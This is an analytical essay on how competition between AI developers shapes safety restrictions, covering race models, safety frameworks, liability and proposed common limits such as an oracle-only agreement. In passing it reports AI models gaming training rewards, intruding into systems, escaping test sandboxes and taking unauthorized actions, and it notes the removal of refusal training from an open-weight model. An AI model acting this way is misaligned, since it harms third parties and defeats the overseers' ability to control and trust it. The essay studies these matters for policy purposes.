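Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. With an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams take risks in that setting, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

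Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised that knowledge increases the danger. Of the three settings, the safest is the one in which teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. If teams already know their own capabilities, also learning their rivals' can raise or lower the risk, depending on the enmity between teams and how much skill matters. This shared knowledge is dangerous when the two best teams discover that they are nearly level.

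This result depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead wins the race. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) allowed for luck, so a team slightly ahead was only slightly more likely to win. Public knowledge was then worse than private knowledge only when small leads nearly decided the race. Otherwise it often helped, because rivals who learned they were far apart competed less.

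### When safety gets cheaper

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, use the term "safety tax" for the money, time, computing power or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. In their model, developers divide their computing power between performance and safety, and better performance can make safety harder to achieve. The number *θ* measures this effect. A 1% gain in performance lowers safety by about *θ*%.

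Suppose computing becomes cheap enough that a developer uses four times as much for both safety and performance, each with square-root returns. Performance doubles. If *θ* is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster halve, for instance from 9:1 to 4.5:1. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds improve by about 40%. Cheaper computing therefore helps safety only when more capable systems aren't much harder to make safe.

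Safety measures that sacrifice less performance can also reduce risk less than expected. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which a breakthrough makes every AI system safer at a given level of performance, and companies respond by building riskier systems to beat their rivals. This is called risk compensation, as when drivers who wear seatbelts drive faster. It usually cancels only part of the safety benefit, but under competition it can cancel all of it.

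Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a month outside the sandbox and cause ten accidents. A new monitor halves the accident rate. If the company then feels safe enough to let its agents take two million such actions a month, there will be ten accidents a month again. Customers get twice as much work done, but outsiders are no safer than before.

The effect disappears once a company has no more performance to gain by taking risks. An agent that already has unrestricted internet access can't be given more, so a better monitor makes it safer. Safety research may therefore help most at the least careful companies, while small improvements may achieve little at moderately careful ones. *Notes on risk compensation* acknowledges that the size of the effect for AI is unknown.

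### Why output restrictions are easy to drop

An AI developer can loosen an output restriction without redesigning its product, for example by raising a filter's threshold or making approval optional. Rivals can copy the change almost as quickly because it takes little new research. Even new kinds of access spread fast. OpenAI released Operator three months after Anthropic first let a model control a computer.

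Loosening restrictions brings an immediate benefit. In the earlier example of the online shop, dropping approvals saves $100 on the first repair. Harm may take much longer to appear; Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to discover an intrusion by one of its own models. A manager whose bonus depends on this quarter's sales therefore has a clear reason to loosen restrictions.

Much of the harm also falls on people who neither made nor bought the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this a market failure, and adds that companies investing heavily in reducing risks may fall behind those that put speed first. Suppose loosening a filter would earn a developer $10 million and cause an expected $100 million of harm. If the developer expects to pay for 5% of the harm, it expects to gain $5 million by loosening the filter. It would leave the filter alone only if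 it expected to pay for more than 10%.

When many companies develop AI, one company's careless decision may be enough to make dangerous outputs available. If five companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a restriction on such outputs is unnecessary, there is a 41% chance that at least one will drop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints, and cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Several had leaders who dismissed safety concerns. Few of these projects could match the leading companies' models, however, so there are far fewer serious competitors.

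### Customers, courts and reputation

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market first, but they don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who then worked at OpenAI, thought the most plausible reason was that companies in older industries pay for more of the harm they cause, through lost sales, damages and regulation (*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, 2019). The three researchers expected the same pressures to act more weakly on AI companies, because customers and regulators can't easily tell how safe a neural network is, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed everything the developer owns.

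Customers will pay for some kinds of safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) describes competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelled bookings. Each agency wants a safer chatbot because mistakes cost it money and put it at a disadvantage to the others. In Tsoy's model, competition generally leads such businesses to spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profits. But the company that supplies the underlying language model may spend too little, because its customers get part of the gain from a safer model.

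The model covers only lower-impact errors. It also leaves out the trade-off between safety and usefulness, because Tsoy assumes that extra safety training never makes a language model less useful. A travel agency pays for safety to protect itself, so it gains nothing from a filter that stops a stranger from getting help with a nerve agent, and it may lose a little if the filter blocks a question about vaccinations for travellers.

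Courts could make developers pay for harm to strangers. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies companies that can release an AI system immediately or test it first. It finds that the interests of a company without competitors match society's when the share of the harm it pays for equals its profit as a share of the total benefit to itself and its customers. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the company should pay for a quarter of the harm. Making it pay for all of the harm would make it too cautious, because it collects only a quarter of the benefit.

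With two companies, liability at this level isn't enough, because each may still release early to win a larger share of the market. Sometimes a company does so only because it expects its rival to. Choi and colleagues also found that when tests reveal little and the two systems are similar, each company may instead wait for the other to release first and discover the dangers. A developer could likewise keep its agents offline while it watches what happens to a rival's agents.

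*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Domingos and Han, 2026) casts some doubt on how well penalties work under pressure. In the experiment, people played companies in a race. According to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which repeated the game with language models as players, a safe choice moved a company forward by 1 and an unsafe choice by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Unsafe choices raised the chance that the company would lose all its earnings at the end.

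People's unsafe choices depended on how the race was going, especially on whether they had fallen behind, rather than on the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. A player who took a risk in this game bore the entire loss, as a company would if it were fully liable. Real companies have lawyers, insurers and more time to think, so they may respond better to penalties, although a company that is losing customers may not.

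Bad publicity has had some effect in tightening restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic took research models off the live internet only after intrusions became public. But publicity also creates pressure to loosen restrictions. Users blocked by Fable 5's filters complained within a day of its launch, while the people the filters protected had no way of knowing it.

### A leader with room to spare

A company far enough ahead can restrict its systems without losing to its rivals. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader whose rivals know its capability chooses complete safety once its lead is at least as large as *e*. Jensen and colleagues found a similar result when one developer gets computing power more cheaply than its competitors. If the discount is large enough, the probability of disaster falls towards zero, because the favoured developer can win and still spend heavily on safety.

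A small discount can have the opposite effect. If it helps a weaker developer catch up, the leader has less room to be careful and both take less care over safety, at least where the safety cost is high. This is awkward for governments, since helping smaller companies compete is normally good policy.

Leaders don't always use their slack for safety, and in AI they may not have it for long. Anthropic withheld models as capable as Mythos Preview from the public for only nine weeks, then relied on filters. A leader's slack also doesn't restrain the companies behind it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied races between states and found that a laggard won't use a risky technology before catching up if it isn't very capable, or if the rivalry is only moderate. People in the race experiment were less patient when they fell behind.

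### Prizes that rivals can share

The race models are most alarming when the winner takes nearly everything. Askell and colleagues admitted that being first may not be worth much in AI. Later entrants can learn from the leader's research, and they know more about what customers want and what regulators will allow. The race may also have no end, so that developers have to keep working to stay ahead.

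The market for agents supports this so far, since several companies sell them and copy one another's features. But Choi and colleagues list reasons why an early lead might last. A company with more users collects more data to improve its models, and a laboratory with the best model can use that model to build the next one faster. Customers also find it hard to leave an agent that has learned their habits. Loosening restrictions strengthens this last advantage, because an agent with access to someone's email and files learns far more about them than a yes/no oracle could.

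Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to measure how much the prize for winning matters in a modelled race between three AI laboratories. The race runs from AI that automates the engineering of AI systems to AI that surpasses scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the laboratories take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, they would take 69 months, with a 4.1% chance. They race partly to win the prize and partly because each bears only some of the risk it creates. Removing only the prize closes more than 90% of the gap between the two chances of catastrophe. In a milder scenario that starts from a 25% chance, it closes 69% of the corresponding gap.

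These figures depend on the order of removal. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the main scenario and 44% in the milder one. Gan also set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, which attributes to the prize whatever the other motives can't explain. The result is therefore better evidence that prizes could matter a lot than that they do.

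More competitors can push companies into a race that none of them wants. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that as the number of companies grows, each shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number, they keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI has become negative. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

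### Restraint that rivals can see

Competition over output restrictions continues after one company loosens them, unlike a race to build the first powerful AI. Rivals can respond by loosening too, and the prospect of fast copying can discourage a company from loosening first. Suppose the two companies from the start of this section can each copy the other's loosening after three months. A company that loosens first earns at a rate of 8 for three months and 3 for the rest of the year, which averages 4.25, less than the 5 it would have earned by keeping the restriction.

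Fast copying also reduces what a cautious company loses. A company that waits, sees its rival loosen and follows three months later averages 2.5 over the year, instead of 1. It then does better by keeping its restriction if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that its rival will too. In the original game, loosening was the better choice however much it trusted its rival. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make such cooperation easier: trust, large gains from cooperating, small losses for a company whose rival cheats, small gains from cheating, and heavy losses if everyone cheats. Fast copying reduces both the gains from cheating and the losses for a company whose rival cheats.

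In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied when two profit-seeking companies would restrain each other without government help. Each company chooses how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. Suppose safety research moves at half the maximum speed of development, and a company's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's does. If disasters occur at a constant rate below 0.5 per unit of time while development is ahead, lasting restraint from a level start isn't an equilibrium. If that rate is above 1, such restraint is an equilibrium, and racing regardless of the circumstances isn't.

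Between 0.5 and 1, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races would earn about 1.5% less by slowing down until the rival caught up than by racing from the start. That small loss is enough to keep the race going, even though both companies would be better off if both held back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion. In its model, a catastrophe hurts both sides whoever causes it, so the risk doesn't affect their choice between going first and going second. That choice depends on their fear of being beaten. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, and its rival can respond. Their assumptions fit output restrictions better because a developer can soon tighten a filter it has loosened, though they fit less well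 if a single leaked pathogen design could cause a catastrophe.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. In the two-company example, a company that could hide its loosening for a whole year would earn 8 instead of 4.25. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when companies see each other's progress only after a delay, restraint in the middle range survives only if the delay is short enough. The seemingly opposite finding by Armstrong and colleagues, that knowledge is dangerous, comes from a model in which teams choose a safety level once and can't react to what they learn.

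Without outside inspection, mutual restraint is harder to sustain for research models than for commercial products. Rivals can discover within hours that a commercial product no longer asks for approval, but they can't see whether a laboratory has reconnected its research models to the internet.

A company that restricts its systems alone may still influence its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one company can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. Gan found that competitors slow down only partly, and that one laboratory's restraint reduces the risk much less than a rule that binds every laboratory.

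## What developers have done under competitive pressure, and proposals for common limits

The largest developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Each company writes its own framework and can change it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all used theirs to keep some freedom to relax their precautions if rivals are less careful.

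### If a rival is less careful

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) contains the most explicit clause on competitors' releases. The clause covers models that could help cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The clause applies to output restrictions because OpenAI's list of possible safeguards includes denying a model "access to output channels" through which it could do harm.

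There is a reasonable argument for the clause. In the earlier example, a filter at the medium threshold blocked 950 harmful requests a day and 50,000 harmless ones. If nine in ten of the blocked attackers can get the same help from a rival's unfiltered model, the filter keeps only 95 of them from getting help, and it blocks about 530 harmless requests for each one. But the clause also lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards. If a rival's filter blocks 60% of harmful requests, OpenAI could weaken its own from 95% to 61% and still be the more protective of the two. Only OpenAI's own judgement of the overall risk would prevent this. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause as soon as it appeared.

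Anthropic made a stricter promise in September 2023 than its current one. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, though Anthropic had always kept the option of revising the policy if other developers didn't make similar commitments. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, keeps this division.

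Anthropic's promise to delay a dangerous model now depends on its competitors. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as the lead lasts |
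| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
| A competitor has such a model and weak safety measures | No commitment to delay |

In the last case, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. That case could easily arise, because a single careless competitor is enough to cause it. If five competitors each have an 80% chance of taking strong precautions, there is only a 33% chance that all five do.

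Anthropic plans to maintain its output filters against known chemical and biological weapons whatever other companies do, so its competition clauses mostly affect when it releases a model. OpenAI's clauses, by contrast, could weaken its filters.

Google DeepMind took a similar position in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described some precautions as recommendations for the industry as a whole, and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

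### Models that anyone can modify

Some developers can't enforce restrictions. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the numbers that the model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the output filter. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either, because users can undo it. Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, undid this training in the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single graphics chip.

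The best open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the leading closed ones. The length of this delay limits what a closed model's filter can achieve. If an open-weight model matched Fable 5's hacking ability eight months after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic's filter would have given defenders eight valuable months to fix their systems. After that, attackers would have an alternative, but the filter would still be diverting the work of honest security staff. An open-weight model with dangerous abilities would also almost automatically trigger OpenAI's clause, since nobody can guarantee that its users will keep any safeguards.

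In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a free open-weight model that displayed all of its reasoning, while OpenAI was showing customers only brief summaries. The next month OpenAI began to show more of the reasoning of its o3-mini model, though still not the raw text. TechCrunch attributed the change to pressure from rivals including DeepSeek (*OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model's thought process*, 2025). This is one of the clearest cases of a developer loosening an output restriction in response to a rival's product, although the restriction had protected OpenAI from copying at least as much as it had protected the public.

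### Did competition cause the changes?

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy because, if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

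But Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. It gave up the promise because it expected its rivals to be less careful. In the race models, such expectations alone can start a race that both companies would prefer to avoid.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that the commitments Anthropic had abandoned included a promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. GovAI, a research organisation, was more favourable in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It judged that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice, but worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

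GovAI is right that a promise nobody would keep has little value. But the old promise might still have influenced rivals, because in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, competitors slow down when one company convincingly commits to a safer approach. Anthropic's commitment now lapses when a competitor is careless, so it can no longer have that effect.

Competition explains some of the other changes less well.

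| Date | Change | Reason given | Role of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | OpenAI shows more of o3-mini's reasoning | Users wanted to follow it | Large |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | A rival's unsafe release would raise the risk anyway | Large |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion in its framework | The risk doesn't fit its definition of severe harm and needs wider solutions | Unclear |
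| May 2025 | Anthropic stops requiring security against sophisticated insiders at its ASL-3 level | The models' abilities didn't warrant it | Possibly some, through launch deadlines |
| February 2026 | Anthropic gives up its unilateral promise | A careful company could fall behind careless ones | Large |
| July 2026 | Anthropic narrows its threshold for automated AI research | The threshold should capture only runaway acceleration | Unclear |
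| August 2026 | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biology filter | It blocked too many harmless requests | Some, since blocked customers can leave |
| October 2026 | OpenAI lets a model approve some of its agents' requests | Convenience for customers | Some |

Companies' stated reasons for relaxing safety rules are only moderately good evidence of their actual reasons. A company under pressure to launch may give a technical reason for relaxing a rule. Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it released the first model that needed it. A company may also blame competition when it drops a promise that had become awkward for other reasons.

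OpenAI's framework no longer requires it to hold back a model for being too persuasive. This change matters particularly for question-answering systems, because persuasion is one of the main ways answers alone can do harm. OpenAI still prohibits using its products to manipulate political views, and says it monitors for misuse.

### Restraint that cost something

Companies sometimes tighten restrictions despite competition. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for nine weeks when it could have been selling it, and both companies paused training in the summer of 2026. Fear of publicity can't explain all of these measures, because some came before the public knew of any incident. In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was finding ways to earn rewards without doing its tasks. In April it froze changes to its training tasks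 for about a month and found problems with more than 10% of them.

These decisions also had commercial benefits. A coding model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product, so even a company that cares only about sales has a reason to fix it. Such a company would not have had the same reason to hold back Mythos Preview, since software companies would have paid for it immediately.

OpenAI's rule about halting development at the "Critical" level seems to have had some effect too. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. It had already paused its largest planned training run, and it released Astra that month with stronger safeguards. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), a spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost of its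 new monitoring directly to customers. That keeps its prices competitive, but the precautions reduce its profits instead.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks competition can also tighten restrictions, a process he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He accepts that the commercial race to the bottom is also very real, and that a leading company has more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field.

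Amodei has an obvious stake in this theory, and his evidence is mostly anecdotal. One recent case fits it. In October 2026 Anthropic gave staff of METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, access similar to its employees'. About a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. But a White House accord had already encouraged similar steps in September, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause. Giving evaluators access also costs a company far less than taking away its customers' agents.

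Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy in November, shortly before its planned stock market listing, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, nevertheless accused the company of racing recklessly towards AI that can improve itself.

### Slowing down together

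By the summer of 2026, many people inside the companies wanted a common limit. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition for coordination on the speed of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes another signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the expected surge in AI abilities to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI so that society had time to prepare for its new abilities. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* described "pacing" as the milder term and noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

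On 31 August Anthropic distinguished two meanings of "pacing". Within a company, it means choosing safety over speed whenever the two conflict. Across the field, it means a process that prevents a race to the bottom, which must be verifiable and needs cooperation between governments and industry. For example, a company might delay a training run to repair a sandbox, while a field-wide rule might bar anyone from starting such a run until an inspector has approved the sandbox.

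The distinction is useful because a company loses less by following a rule that also binds its rivals. It can also become an excuse, since a company that supports a common rule can keep racing until one exists. Anthropic asked for a mechanism that was "lawful" as well as verifiable. Competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products, so companies may need a government's help to coordinate.

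In an essay earlier in the autumn, Amodei proposed that companies give evaluators the kind of access employees have, that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together, and that the United States seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His November sequel suggests five elements for legislation. Three are risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. The other two would limit the speed of development, partly to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei considers stopping AI altogether neither feasible nor desirable. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic is preparing a more detailed policy.

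None of these proposals would directly limit what an AI system may output. Auditors could check whether a filter works or whether a sandbox is sealed, but a company could pass every audit and still sell agents with unrestricted internet access.

### A limit based on prediction

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

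Such an agreement needs a measure of ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text; lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Perplexity is 2^*H*, where *H* is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each token, so reducing *H* from 2 to 1.9 lowers perplexity from 4 to about 3.7. Developers might agree, for example, not to go below 3.7 on a certain collection of text without showing stronger safeguards.

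Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

His last and most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached the perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its agents by giving them more practice. Anthropic believes that flawed tasks in this kind of training contributed to its models' attacks on real systems, so the limit might encourage the training that most needs care. A developer could also game the test by making its model predict the chosen text badly.

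OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit would restrict how capable a model can be rather than what it can output, so a moderately capable agent could still send anything to the internet. An output restriction would let a developer build a far more capable model but release only a yes or no answer from it. Output restrictions are easier to measure in one respect, because an inspector can see whether a system has a network connection without measuring its intelligence.

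### What governments can do now

Governments have so far concentrated on releases, tests and documents.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What it covers | Does it reach outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pre-release framework | Voluntary | Government access to top models up to 30 days before release | Not directly |
| US export-control order against Anthropic | Ended on 1 July | Supply of its two most advanced models | It stopped all output to customers |
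| White House accord | Voluntary | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Not directly |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Evaluations, and power to block dangerous models | Not directly |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before an advanced model's release | Possibly, as a condition of approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, liability, limits on the growth of capabilities | Indirectly, through liability |
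| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since 2 August | Evaluations, market access and fines | Possibly, as a condition of staying on the market |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Through what companies write in their frameworks |

The American framework began with an executive order in June that disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were available again on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argued that this amounted to a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information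 about the framework. Companies can't easily plan their safeguards if they don't know what the government will ask for.

The order was broader than any filter, since it cut off accountants and students as well as hackers. It also showed that the government can stop a product within days. But if the government can only withdraw a model completely or leave it on sale, it has no good response to a moderately risky feature, such as an agent that can make payments without approval.

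On 29 September, six companies signed an accord at the White House. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they agreed to four layers of oversight, including internal controls and independent audits, and that the White House was considering making the framework binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. An accord without penalties doesn't change the incentives to race, though audits might help companies see whether their rivals are keeping their promises.

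Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals in Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, such as breaking into a stranger's computer. This would give developers a direct financial reason to restrict what their agents can connect to, but most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

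Anthropic has drafted its own bill. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked version as stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He didn't think it was clearly better than passing no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The EU has the strongest powers already in force. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the two companies in the earlier race example each had annual sales of $5 billion, the largest fine would be $150 million, half of what a company could gain in a year by loosening its restrictions first. Losing access to the European market would cost far more, so the power to restrict sales is probably the better deterrent.

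It is less clear whether the EU's powers cover research models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after their agents escaped from test environments. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers thought a research exemption put such tests outside the law.

Legal requirements have already affected how OpenAI writes about its rivals. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, has no clause that relaxes safeguards when a competitor's are weaker. OpenAI (2026) says that the *Preparedness Framework*, which does have such a clause, remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths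 or $1 billion in damage from one incident. It says that OpenAI runs models in sandboxes with "restricted egress by default", which means limits on outbound traffic. Two months after publishing it, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out.

### An agreement to build only oracles

A common rule could instead limit what AI systems are allowed to do with their answers. Under an oracle-only agreement, developers could sell systems that answer questions (oracles), but not sell or run systems that act by themselves (agents). Russell recommended in 2018 that developers build oracles and hold off on agents. Armstrong had already pointed out that people with very different values could all accept a safe oracle.

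Such a rule might be easier to agree on than a general pause because companies would still have something to sell. Suppose, as before, that two companies each earn 3 a year if both sell agents freely, and that one earns 8 while it is the only seller. If a complete pause would reduce each company's earnings to 1, neither would have a reason to agree to it. But if each could earn 4 by selling only oracles, because they would avoid the accidents and lawsuits that agents cause, both would gain by agreeing. The rule would also avoid the argument over perplexity, since nobody would have to measure how capable an oracle was.

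Cheating would still be profitable unless the rival noticed it quickly. A company that secretly sold agents for a fraction *t* of the year, until its rival found out and did the same, would earn 8*t* + 3(1 − *t*). This is less than the 4 it would earn from oracles only if *t* is below 0.2, so the rival would have to find out within about ten weeks. If oracles earned each company 3.2 instead of 4, the rival would have to find out within about two weeks. If oracles earned each company less than 3, the companies would prefer to race.

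Developers probably earn less from oracles than from agents, since buyers already pay billions of dollars a year for agents. When Russell made his suggestion, developers would have given up only products that didn't exist yet, but now they would have to withdraw agents their customers already use.

Verification is difficult because a free-text oracle is easy to turn into an agent. A customer can write a short program that sends the oracle a task, runs the commands it suggests, and reports the results. The developer sees only questions and answers. To prevent this, the agreement would have to bind customers too, or it would have to limit oracles to short answers from a fixed list, and that limit would remove most of their remaining value.

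Checking what companies do internally would be harder still, because outsiders would have no product to examine. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a company that secretly kept its agents for research could develop its next model faster than rivals that gave theirs up. Embedded evaluators could look for such agents, but they would need access to all of a company's computers, and governments would have to accept similar inspections in other countries. Amodei welcomed a new hotline between the United States and China for reporting AI incidents, but each side chooses what to report.

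Open-weight models make defection easier, since anyone can run one as an agent. The agreement could stop the publication of new ones if every country with a capable developer joined, but it couldn't recall copies already downloaded. Defenders would then be worse off in one respect, because a hospital that obeyed the rule would have to search its software for flaws by asking an oracle questions, while a criminal could use an older open-weight agent to attack the hospital.

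A narrower agreement would be easier to reach. OpenAI and Anthropic have already taken many of their research models off the live internet, so a rule requiring every developer to do the same would require little change from those two and remove the advantage of any developer that hadn't. It would not restrict customers' agents. Inspectors could check outbound connections and logs without judging how intelligent a model was, although a determined company could still hide a connection. The rule would not protect anyone from the agents that companies sell, but it would apply to the models that developers know least about.
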